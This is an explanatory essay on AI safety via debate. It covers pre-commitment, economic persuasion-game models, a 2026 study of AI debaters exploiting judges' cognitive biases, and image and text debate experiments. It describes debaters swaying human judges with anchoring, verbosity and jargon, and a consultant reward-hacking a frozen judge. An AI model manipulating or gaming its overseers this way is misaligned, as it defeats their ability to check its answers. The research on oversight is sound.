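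Even with a limit of one revealed pixel, the players can establish the colours of many pixels without revealing any. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If this is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he has more or less admitted that she is right.

In the researchers' example, Alice honestly says that the photograph shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to invent something about those pixels too, and the debate goes on until he disputes a pixel that Alice can reveal. Revealing a pixel can settle its colour, but the players may still disagree about what the colour means. If they agree that a patch is dark, but Alice says it's a nose and Bob says it's fur,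 revealing the patch won't prove either of them right.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, since making up a detailed lie takes a lot of thought. They didn't publish win rates and left formal experiments for later.

The cat-or-dog games had no free-form version, and one would have made little difference because the liar had only one lie to choose from. Bob got into trouble because each detail he added had to fit everything he had said before. Unlike the digit network, the cat-or-dog judge heard both players' claims and could question them.

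## What a judge can infer from knowing each side's position

A second possible benefit of pre-commitment is that once a debater has declared its answer, the judge can learn from the evidence it leaves out. In the cat-or-dog game, if Bob has to argue for a dog and never mentions the ears, the ears probably don't help him.

Economists have studied this kind of inference for decades, using models in which someone with a stake in a decision can withhold evidence but can't fake it. The 2018 digit game had the same restriction. Applying the economists' results to AI debate still takes some extrapolation.

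### A seller, a sceptical buyer and a missing certificate

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called these models persuasion games. In his main example, a salesman earns more commission the more he sells. He can report or conceal any fact about his product but can't misreport it, and the buyer buys more if she expects higher quality.

Suppose a product is equally likely to have any grade from 1 to 5, and the seller has a certificate that states the grade. If the seller doesn't show it, the buyer at first assumes the grade is 3, the average.

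1. Sellers with a 4 or 5 show their certificates, because they do better than 3 by doing so. The hidden grades are then 1, 2 and 3, which average 2.
2. The buyer realises this and lowers her guess to 2. Sellers with a 3 now show their certificates, and the hidden grades average 1.5.
3. She lowers her guess to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 show theirs. A missing certificate now means grade 1.

Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion without the intermediate steps. A seller can always show everything, so he never has to accept an estimate below his true grade. The buyer understands how sellers behave, so her estimates must be right on average. If no estimate is too low and the average is right, none can be too high either. The seller therefore discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium where the buyer takes each report seriously.

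For this to work, the buyer must know that the seller wants to sell as much as possible, and she must be able to tell when he is hiding something, as if she could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Reporting must also cost him nothing. Pre-commitment gives a judge only the first kind of knowledge. She learns what the debater wants her to believe, but not what evidence the debater has.

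Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to a debate with limited turns. If the facts are independent and of the same kind, there is an equilibrium where the seller shows the best ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the seller has twenty customer ratings, can show three, and picks a 9 and two 8s, the buyer concludes that the other seventeen are 8 or lower.

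The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate doesn't reason about motives, which is why the fire exit example ended at 50%. Suppose one debater has committed to "all five exits are open" and the other to "at least one is closed". The first reports four open exits, and the second reports nothing relevant. The second debater could have won by reporting the fifth exit if it were closed, so a judge who does consider motives can infer that it is open. This assumes the second debater knew about the fifth exit and had a turn to report it.

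### When the position is unknown or can change

Now suppose the buyer consults an adviser who has seen the certificate. The adviser is equally likely to be working for the seller or for a rival who wants her to buy less, and she can't tell which.

An adviser working for the seller hides grades 1 and 2, and one working for the rival hides grades 4 and 5. The buyer doesn't know which of them employs the adviser, so she can infer only that a hidden grade is 3 on average, which she would have guessed anyway. However well she understands advisers, she ends up with the wrong grade two times in five. If she knew who employed the adviser, silence would mean a 1 from the seller's adviser and a 5 from the rival's.

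A debater that can still change its answer creates the same difficulty. In the fox photograph, suppose a debater could show both the eye and the muzzle but shows only the eye. If it has committed to "cat", the judge can infer that the muzzle doesn't look like a cat's. If it might still say "cat" or "dog", she can infer only that the muzzle fails to support at least one of them. She learns almost nothing from this, because a feature rarely supports two answers that exclude each other.

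Making the debater name its answer at the end doesn't fully solve this. The judge can then go back over the omissions, but the debater, knowing what it left out, can choose an answer that makes those omissions look innocent.

Uncertainty about motives also makes advice less useful when advisers can't prove their claims. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019) model a listener who hears several advisers but doesn't know which of them share her interests and which want the same decision whatever the facts are. She wants to rely most on the best-informed adviser, but that adviser may be biased. The more uncertain she is, the less she gains from having specialists among her advisers. When she is uncertain enough, she does best by counting their votes and requiring a certain majority.

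### When an opponent makes up for a naive judge

An opponent can do some of the reasoning that the judge would otherwise have to do. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, as is commonly believed. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can make up for her weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

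The certificate example shows why opposition matters. A naive buyer always treats a missing certificate as a 3, so a lone seller can fool her by hiding a 1 or 2. A second seller of the same product would hide the same certificates, but a rival who has copies and wants her to buy less would show her the 1s and 2s. The seller shows the 4s and 5s, and nobody needs to show a 3, so she is right every time without having to think about anyone's motives.

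The second argument for pre-commitment is weaker if the opponent reveals whatever a debater hides, because the judge then has little need to interpret omissions. Omissions matter more when the opponent has too few turns, lacks the evidence, or would be worse off for reporting it.

Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, analyse what happens when reporting is costly. Two parties know the true value of something, and the judge knows that one wants a low estimate and the other a high one. Suppose values run from 0 to 100, are most often near 50, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. If reporting costs each party as much as it would gain from a ten-point change in the estimate, both stay silent when the value is between 40 and 60, where most cases lie.

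The judge might do better by refusing to hear the party that wants a high estimate. Silence from the party that wants a low estimate would then suggest a high value, so that party would have a reason to report middling values. The unreported values would be at the top of the range, where there are fewer cases. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) also finds that an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosure is costly. AI debaters can write with little effort, so the closest equivalent to a disclosure cost is probably a tight limit on turns or words.

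### Who should have been able to prove it

Silence is also harder to interpret if a party might have nothing to show. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. As Emons and Fluet describe Shin's model, the decision is yes or no, reporting is free, and each party may have no evidence. The arbitrator knows which decision each party wants. Shin finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if an arbitrator working alone would be as well informed as they are on average, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the right party.

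For example, a builder and a homeowner disagree about whether a wall is sound, and the odds are even. If it is sound, the builder has a 90% chance of being able to prove it. If it isn't, the homeowner has a 30% chance of being able to prove that. Neither of them shows anything. This happens with 10% of sound walls and 70% of unsound ones, so the probability that the wall is sound is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.7} = 12.5\%.$$

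An arbitrator who rules against the builder whenever both parties are silent will be wrong in 5% of all disputes. One who investigates alone, finds the truth 60% of the time (the average of the two parties' chances) and guesses the rest of the time will be wrong in 20%. If each party had a 60% chance of finding proof, the two procedures would be equally accurate in this simplified example, so the first arbitrator's advantage comes from knowing which party was more likely to find proof.

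Two copies of the same AI model have the same knowledge, but one may have the answer that is easier to prove. A debater who says that a program contains a bug can usually point to it, while a debater who says there is no bug can't easily show that every line is correct. If neither produces evidence, the judge has some reason to doubt that there is a bug. She can only infer this if she knows which debater claimed what, but experimenters don't always show the judge a debater's answer.

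Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, are less optimistic about hearing both parties. In their model, evidence is costly to produce. The adversarial judge decides from the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. Neither method is always better, because the parties have better information than the investigator, but each side's strongest evidence may not represent the evidence as a whole.

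### What a judge can learn from partial proof

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) look for rules of inference that lead a judge to the whole truth even if she knows very little about the parties' preferences or strategies and they can prove only some of their claims. When she knows only that their preferences conflict, she needs surprisingly little proof.

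Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about whether a leak started in the kitchen, the bathroom or the roof. It started in the kitchen. Nobody can prove this, but either party can disprove the other two answers. The judge accepts the most recently named answer until someone disproves it, and that person then names the next one.

If the tenant says "bathroom", the landlord can disprove it and say "kitchen", which the tenant can't disprove. If the landlord says "roof" instead, the tenant can disprove that and say "kitchen". This works even if the judge doesn't know which answers each side prefers, as long as whenever one of them prefers a false answer to the truth, the other prefers the truth.

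The zero-sum reward in AI debate creates this kind of conflict, at least when the debaters defend different answers. *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, an earlier working paper by Lipman and Seppi, also assumes that the parties care only about what the decision-maker does, like debaters whose only reward is the verdict. The judge's rule in the leak example requires answers specific enough to disprove, and a disproved answer can never return. But the rule doesn't require pre-commitment, because a party can give up one answer and later name another.

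### Committing to an answer or to a rule for disclosing evidence

Economists often use "commitment" in a different sense. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, the persuader decides in advance how to produce and disclose evidence, and must follow that rule whatever the evidence turns out to be. This kind of commitment can help the persuader.

Suppose a dealer offers a museum 100 paintings, of which 20 are genuine. The museum will buy any painting that is at least as likely to be genuine as forged. If the dealer could prove which ones were genuine and had not committed to anything, the museum would treat a missing proof as a sign of forgery, so the dealer would sell 20 paintings.

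Now the dealer commits to a laboratory test and promises to publish every result. The test passes all 20 genuine paintings and a quarter of the 80 forgeries, so 40 pass. Half of these are genuine, which is just enough for the museum to buy them all. The dealer has doubled his sales, even though the museum knows exactly how the test works. If the museum loses as much on each forgery as it gains on each genuine painting, it is no better off than if it had bought nothing.

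Pre-commitment in debate fixes the answer but leaves the debater free to choose its evidence. The judge can learn from those choices because the debater makes them after it knows the evidence. If debaters also designed a disclosure rule in advance, as the dealer did, they might choose one that gives the judge just enough information to agree with them. Another reason to have an opponent is that one who could identify the forgeries would make this much harder.

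### Rhetoric, and the 2026 detective study

In most of these models, judges respond only to what the evidence shows and what its absence implies. Human judges also respond to how a debater talks, and may do so even when they know what the debater is trying to prove. This is probably the main objection to relying on declared positions.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with debates about detective stories. In each debate, one AI system argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could choose and interpret facts from the story but had instructions not to invent any, much like Milgrom's salesman.

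The researchers started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

- Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the information that comes first.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers.
- Fallacy oversight means failing to notice bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Pro-jargon bias is the tendency to trust technical or legal language that adds nothing of substance.

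The researchers applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, with two versions of each. This produced 64 manipulated debates, alongside four ordinary ones. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each read one debate and decided who was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half the time without it would win about 59% of the time if it used the manipulation and about 41% if its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The verbose versions also added another supporting reason, so their effect may not come only from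 length.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is larger than the effect of the rhetoric but harder to interpret, because that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Some of the gap could come from two of the mysteries being harder.

Both sides had fixed positions throughout, so fixing a position doesn't make judges immune to rhetoric. The study can't show whether it makes them less vulnerable, because there was no version in which a side could change its accusation. The debaters also opened with facts that favoured their side and made their accusations in the next two turns. Under pre-commitment, the accusations would have come first.

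Defenders of debate can also point out that the opponent never got to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. A real opponent could have named the fallacy or translated the jargon. Exposing the manipulation this way might help, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

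The debates were also unusually likely to produce an effect, because the researchers tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They told the debaters which techniques to use, so they didn't test whether debaters would discover them through training. But training against human verdicts would give debaters an incentive to discover them, because the techniques shifted verdicts without any change in the underlying story.

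Liu and colleagues don't think their results make debate hopeless. They suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, comparing this to checklists proposed for courtroom judges. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their verdicts. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, and they haven't tested whether directing judges towards physical evidence would improve their accuracy.

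## Naming an answer first, second or last

The judge in the 2018 digit game never learned which digits the players had named, and the honest player always had the true one. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a new version of the game that changes both rules. The first debater can name any answer, and some judges can see it. The second debater names its answer early, late or not at all. The post is not peer-reviewed, but the researchers have published their code and saved results.

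### Four cells out of 36

The researchers used three collections of small pictures with ten classes each: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also made a "whitened" version of each, for six datasets in total. In a whitened version, every class has the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can then do no better than guess, so the judge has to recognise more complicated patterns.

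Each picture is divided into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, sees only four. There are 58,905 ways to choose those four. On MNIST, a judge trained on random cells names the right digit 60.6% of the time when it sees four random cells. If someone who knows what a full-picture classifier would answer picks the four cells that best support that answer, the same judge is right 99.2% of the time.

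The first debater, Alice, names a class before anyone reveals a cell, and she can't change it. In two-turn games, she reveals two cells and then the second debater, Bob, reveals two. In four-turn games, they alternate, one cell at a time. Nobody tells Alice to defend the correct class, so she names whichever class will earn her the most if both sides play well. This let the researchers measure selection accuracy, which was not possible in the 2018 experiment, and they treat it as their main metric.

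The players are search procedures, not trained models. They search every possible game when the judge is frozen. An exhaustive search would be too slow while the judge is still learning, so the researchers then allowed 1,296 judge evaluations per picture under every set of rules. A consultant compares 1,296 random sets of four cells. In a two-turn debate, Alice considers 36 pairs of cells and Bob considers 36 replies to each. In a four-turn debate, each player considers six cells at every turn.

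### The three rules for Bob

Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the judge gives to class *c* once all four cells are visible, and let *a* be the class Alice named. The researchers compared three rules:

- **No rival answer.** Bob only attacks. Alice's payoff is *p*(*a*), and Bob tries to make it as small as possible.
- **Early rival answer.** Bob names a class *b* straight after Alice, before anyone reveals a cell. Alice's payoff is *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*).
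- **Late rival answer.** Bob names his class after all four cells are out. He picks the class with the highest probability, so Alice's payoff is *p*(*a*) − max *p*(*c*), where the maximum runs over all ten classes.

The researchers object to the first rule because Bob can criticize without ever having to defend an alternative, and his attacks could leave the judge with too little confidence in a good answer. Making him name an answer fixes this, but if he names it early and is allowed to choose the same one as Alice, the debate can stop producing useful evidence.

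Suppose the picture shows a 7 and Alice says so. Bob's best alternative answer is 1, and if both debaters played well, the judge would assign 60% probability to 7 and 30% to 1.

1. If Bob names 1, Alice's payoff is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and Bob's is −0.3.
2. If Bob also names 7, Alice's payoff is *p*(7) − *p*(7) = 0, whatever the judge sees.
3. Bob prefers 0 to −0.3, so he names 7.
4. Every set of cells now gives both players zero. Alice gains nothing by revealing the top stroke of the 7, and Bob gains nothing by revealing an empty corner. The judge ends up with cells that are effectively random.

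Alice still has to choose her answer carefully, because if she had named 1, Bob could have named 7 and beaten her. When her answer is strong, the early rule can therefore lead to a good answer supported by useless evidence.

Under the late rule, Bob can't guarantee himself a zero in advance. Alice has to reveal cells that keep 7 in first place, while Bob looks for cells that let any other digit overtake it. But her payoff is zero whether the 7 wins narrowly or by a wide margin, so she has no reason to make her case stronger than it needs to be.

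The researchers could instead have banned matching answers, but they argue against this because nobody can reliably tell whether two answers to an open-ended question really differ, and a similarity measure could cause unexpected problems in training. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates about code, logic and mathematics, describes a related difficulty with text. Its researchers gave up on debates between two proposers because neither proposer had any incentive to engage with the other if its reward depended only on the quality of its final answer.

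### Results when the judge sees only the cells

To compare the rules, the researchers trained a separate judge under each one. After every batch of games, they adjusted the judge's weights towards the true labels, and the debaters worked out their best moves against the updated judge. The table gives the MNIST results, in percent, for judges that could not see the debaters' answers and judges that could.

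| Rule for Bob | Turns | Judge accuracy, answers hidden | Selection accuracy, answers hidden | Judge accuracy, answers shown | Selection accuracy, answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival answer | 2 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| Early rival answer | 2 | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Late rival answer | 2 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| No rival answer | 4 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
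| Early rival answer | 4 | 58.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Late rival answer | 4 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

The same-answer failure is easy to see when answers are hidden. In two-turn games under the early rule, the judge was right 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than a judge shown random cells, even though Alice's answers were right 93.8% of the time.

The late rule repaired most of the damage to the evidence and raised judge accuracy to 87.8%, still below the 92.3% the judge reached when Bob named no answer. Late naming had the lowest selection accuracy of the three rules, at 88.1%, compared with 93.8% for early naming. It also came last in the four-turn games.

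The order of choices may explain some of this. If Alice names a false digit, Bob can name the true one without waiting. If she names the true digit, he has to find a false one that beats it, and waiting lets him choose the one that best fits the cells. Late naming therefore helps Bob mainly when Alice's answer is true.

The judges also differed from rule to rule, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For each debate, the researchers trained a second judge on cells in shuffled order, so that it couldn't tell which debater had revealed which cell. With these judges, selection accuracy in two-turn games was 92.1% under the late rule and 94.3% under the early rule, which narrowed the gap from 5.7 points to 2.2.

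The shuffled judges also provide evidence on whether a judge can learn from knowing each side's motives. When Bob named no answer and the judge couldn't see Alice's, knowing who had revealed each cell raised judge accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn games, and from 73.7% to 85.2% in four-turn games. This looks like the kind of inference economists describe, but the researchers point out that the judge may only have used the information to work out which digit Alice had named.

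### Results when the judge also sees the answers

In the other set of experiments, the judge received Alice's answer as an extra input, along with Bob's if he had named one. The differences between the rules almost disappeared. In two-turn MNIST games, judge accuracy was 93.3% with no answer from Bob, 94.0% with an early one and 94.1% with a late one.

Judge accuracy and selection accuracy were also nearly identical in every condition, because the judge had learned to adopt Alice's answer most of the time. Alice names the class that the judge will score highest, so she would have no reason to prefer the true one if the judge believed every claim equally. But training penalises the judge whenever it accepts a false answer, and it learns to lower its score when the cells reveal a lie. Alice therefore does better by avoiding lies of that sort, though she still benefits from lies that the judge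 can't detect from four cells.

The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of judges too closely. The judges that saw answers used a narrower image network and combined its output with the answers in an extra layer, so a one-point difference between the sets could easily come from the design. The design is unlikely to explain a jump as large as the one from 58.4% to 94.0% under the early rule, especially as the judge that did not see answers had the wider image network.

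That jump doesn't mean the evidence improved. Bob can still copy Alice's answer and bring the payoff to zero, and then neither player has an incentive to choose informative cells. A judge that usually accepts the "7" it is given will score well even if the cells are uninformative. A person who wants to check why an answer is right could be no better off than before.

The hidden-answer judges were more accurate when they had information about who revealed each cell, but the same information made little difference here. With no rival answer and two turns, the shuffled judge scored 94.1%, while the judge with this information scored 93.3%. This fits the suspicion that the hidden-answer judges were mainly inferring Alice's answer.

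The researchers recommend testing late naming in more realistic debates, but their results give it little support on the measure they consider most important. When the judge could read the answers, early and late naming tied on MNIST in two-turn games. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, selection accuracy was 76.2% with early naming and 75.5% with late naming, and in four-turn games it was 67.5% and 66.8%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The argument for late naming depends on the quality of the evidence when the judge can't read the answers, which is unusual outside an experiment. In a text debate, late naming would also give Bob the advantages of a free-form debater.

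The question the judge answered mattered more than the timing of Bob's answer. In a third design, the researchers trained the judge to say only whether Alice's answer was correct, and the debaters tried to raise or lower that probability. Selection accuracy dropped to between 9.8% and 10.3% for ten of the thirteen judges, about what guessing among ten classes would give, and the best judge reached only 20.4%. This happened even though the judges' training error fell steadily. It can happen if Alice's answers become wrong so often that "incorrect" is nearly always the right verdict. The judge then looks accurate, and Alice has no incentive to name the true class.

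The researchers therefore advise training a judge to give a probability for every possible answer. For language models without this training, they suggest asking how likely each debater's answer is to be correct, rather than who won. They don't know how best to train a judge when there are too many possible answers to list.

Elasky and Nakasako also found that the debaters' answers can help a judge more than their arguments do. In their text debates, where both sides chose their own positions, a judge who saw only the answers did at least as well as one who read the whole debate.

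### A single consultant did about as well

The consultant in these experiments chooses its own answer and all four cells, so it is closer to open consultancy than to the version with randomly assigned answers. With a trained judge, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. On MNIST, judge accuracy under consultancy was 95.8% with answers hidden and 94.4% with answers shown, higher than under any debate rule. On whitened Fashion-MNIST with answers shown, the consultant's selection accuracy was 75.5%, and the best debate rule beat it by less than one percentage point.

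Debate had more room to improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the consultant with the full search budget named the right class 47.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a judge that saw whole pictures. In a smaller run with 144 sets of cells per picture, selection accuracy was 46.0% for two-turn debate under the late rule and 44.9% for consultancy, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

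Comparing judge accuracy is somewhat unfair, because Bob controls half the cells in a debate and uses them to hurt Alice's case. The researchers suggest a future experiment in which Alice reveals three cells and Bob reveals one. They still defend fixing the total at four cells, because a good protocol should get more out of the same amount of information.

They also wondered whether debate needs arguments as well as evidence. As a minimal form of argument, they let the players attach a one-bit signal to each cell, with no meaning fixed in advance, so a useful code could emerge during training. The players used the signals and the judge responded to them, but accuracy barely changed. In two-turn debates on whitened Fashion-MNIST, it was 71.9% with signals and 71.7% without. Alice's signals mostly repeated the answer that the judge could already see.

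With trained judges, the four-turn debates almost always did worse than the two-turn ones, and the researchers found no clear reason. Extra turns don't seem to be harmful on their own, because the two lengths gave nearly the same selection accuracy when the players could search every possible game against a frozen judge. The limited search, which considered only six cells at each turn, may have contributed.

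### Debate protects a frozen judge

Debate did much better than consultancy when the judge could not adapt. Here the judge had learned only from random cells, and the players searched the whole game for ways to raise their reward. All of these debates used the rule under which Bob names no answer. The table shows selection accuracy in percent for full-strength players in two-turn debates. Its second column gives the accuracy of a simple alternative with no strategic choice of evidence. This method averages the judge's probabilities over all 58,905 sets of cells and names the class with the highest average.

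| Dataset | Averaging over all sets of cells | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

The consultant's poor results on the whitened pictures are a case of reward hacking. Among the 58,905 sets of cells, a few make the judge very confident in a wrong class, and a consultant with unlimited search will find them. In a debate, Alice chooses only half of the cells, so Bob can usually prevent such a set by choosing different ones.

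The researchers tested how this depends on the players' strength by using quantilizers, which choose at random from the best options. A quantilizer plays better when it chooses from fewer options, and one that chooses from all of them reveals cells at random. The players randomised only their choice of cells. Alice or the consultant still named the class that would do best on average, given how both sides would choose cells.

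At the weakest setting, consultancy and debate both reduce to the averaging method in the table. That method is surprisingly accurate because the judge's errors on different sets of cells tend to cancel out. As the consultant became stronger, selection accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. At full strength, debate's accuracy ranged from 4.0 points below the averaging method's to 1.8 points above it.

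Even at its best setting, with both players equally strong, debate beat averaging by no more than 2.9 points. The researchers conclude that Bob mostly acts as a regulariser, keeping Alice away from the judge's rarest and worst mistakes. They see little sign of the advantage that complexity theory predicts, in which an opponent lets a weak judge settle problems it couldn't settle with a single adviser. The results with trained judges support their view, since debate lost its lead once the judge learned to deal with selected evidence.

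The benefit could be larger in other settings. Averaging works on these pictures because random cells usually favour the true class, but random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it. Larger judges might also make better use of an opponent. Debate may be most useful when a judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to interpret it, because a judge with unlimited computing power could work out all the arguments itself.

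When Bob was stronger, Alice's answers generally became slightly more accurate, but the judge's own verdicts became less accurate because the cells were harder to read. An experimenter who reported only judge accuracy would have concluded that a stronger critic makes debate worse.

### Why this doesn't repeat the 2018 comparison

The late rule looks much like the free-form digit game. If Alice names the true digit, Bob wins when the judge rates any false digit highest, as the uncommitted liar did in 2018.

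The 2018 comparison used the same frozen judge with and without commitment. In the new study, however, Bob never names an answer in the frozen-judge games, and each trained judge learned under only one naming rule. The differences between early and late naming therefore include effects on both the players and the judge. Alice also chooses her own answer, so her selection accuracy can't be compared with the win rate of a player who always argues for the true answer.

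The new study varies the commitment rule only for the critic. Alice, whose answer the system would eventually output, commits before the first cell is revealed under every rule. Testing pre-commitment for her would have required games in which she could wait until all the cells were revealed.

If Alice could name her answer last, with a judge that sees only the cells and a payoff of *p*(*a*), she would name the class the judge already favoured, so her answer could never be more accurate than the judge's verdict. In the two-turn games with a frozen judge, her early answers were right 95.3% of the time on MNIST, compared with 88.8% for the judge, and 93.0% compared with 72.8% on the whitened version. These gaps suggest that an answer chosen to survive many possible replies can be more reliable than the verdict on the one set of cells the judge finally sees. They don't measure the benefit of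 committing early, because both players would choose different cells if Alice could wait.

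## Assigned answers and chosen answers in text debates

Alice chose her own answer in the picture games and then had to keep it. Debaters in most text experiments also have to keep their answers, but the experimenter assigns those answers. These experiments have no comparison group where debaters can change their answers, so they can't show the effect of making debaters keep them.

### What assignment guarantees and what it hides

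By assigning the answers, experimenters can ensure that one side defends the truth in every debate. If debaters choose their own answers, two copies of the same model might both pick the wrong one, and neither would defend the right one. Assignment also lets researchers compare how well the same model argues for true and false answers.

The drawback of assigning answers is that the results no longer depend on what the debaters would have answered. Suppose one model would choose the true answer to 95% of the questions and another to only 55%, but both argue equally well for whichever side they are given. Judges would be equally accurate with either model in assigned debates. If the models had to choose their own answers, as a trained system eventually would, the first would be far more useful.

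False answers may also be easier to catch when they are assigned than when the model chooses them. A model assigned a false answer to an easy question has to defend something it would never have said otherwise. Supervisors care most about the errors a model would make by itself, which tend to come on harder questions.

### Early experiments with assigned sides

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's undergraduate debate team, debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations certified as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

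When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending assigned falsehoods. Human consultants with a false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 had the false answer (87%) than when it had the true one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie is a strong sign of which answer the consultant was assigned. A model might not reveal itself this way if it had chosen a wrong answer because it believed that answer was right.

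Timing can also reveal which debater was assigned the dishonest side. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the researchers showed the judge each pair of speeches only when both were ready.

The "honest" side defended the answer marked correct in the answer key. After each debate, the debaters rated whether that answer really was correct, and about 13% of the ratings described it as completely arguable or as probably or definitely wrong. Such questions were still usable because the judge's task was to guess which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

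A system answering real users would have no answer key, and the right answer to an unclear question may depend on why the user is asking. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may then need to question the judge before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use this conversation to talk the judge into a reading of the question that suits its case. Pre-commitment would not prevent this, because the manipulation happens before the debater commits.

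In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate reading questions from the same collection. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the arguments. Kenton and colleagues interpreted these results to mean that the verified quotations mattered more than the arguments, because quotations alone helped judges more than both together.

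Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win, which made judges more accurate. But the sides were still assigned during training, so debaters were rewarded for defending whichever answer they got, never for choosing the true one. Such training can make a model better at arguing without making it more likely to choose the true answer. Later experiments that train a generator against a critic do reward the choice of answer, because the generator writes its own solution.

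### Open debate, and what judges do with a wrong choice

Kenton and colleagues came closer to measuring what happens when models choose their own answers. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question had one true and one false option. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B.

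With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its results against a judge answering alone were mixed. Debate helped most judges when only the debaters could read the source article. On questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when judging its own debates.

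In open debate, the protagonist defends the model's own answer. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without an article and 71% of those with images. Both debaters were the same model, so in 12%, 16% and 29% of the assigned debates, respectively, the debater defending the correct answer was arguing against the model's own answer.

In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted the protagonist's answer less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when that answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

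Whether this trade raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model chooses correctly. Let *s* be the share of questions on which it picks the true answer, *r* the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *w* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Overall judge accuracy is

$$s\,r + (1-s)\,w.$$

If debate lowers *r* by one point compared with consultancy, it has to raise *w* by *s*/(1 − *s*) points to break even. The last column of the table shows this number for each type of task.

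| Type of task | What the judge sees | Model picks the true answer | Gain on wrong choices that offsets a one-point loss on right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The question, but not the article the debaters can read | 88% | 7.3 points |
| Closed | The same question as the debaters, with no article | 84% | 5.3 points |
| Multimodal | The same question and image as the debaters | 71% | 2.4 points |

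The break-even point is highest on extractive tasks, where open consultancy did give higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the two were roughly equal with the strongest judge, while weaker judges still did better with open consultancy. Because the model already gets most of the questions right, an experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that the opponent was useless or harmful.

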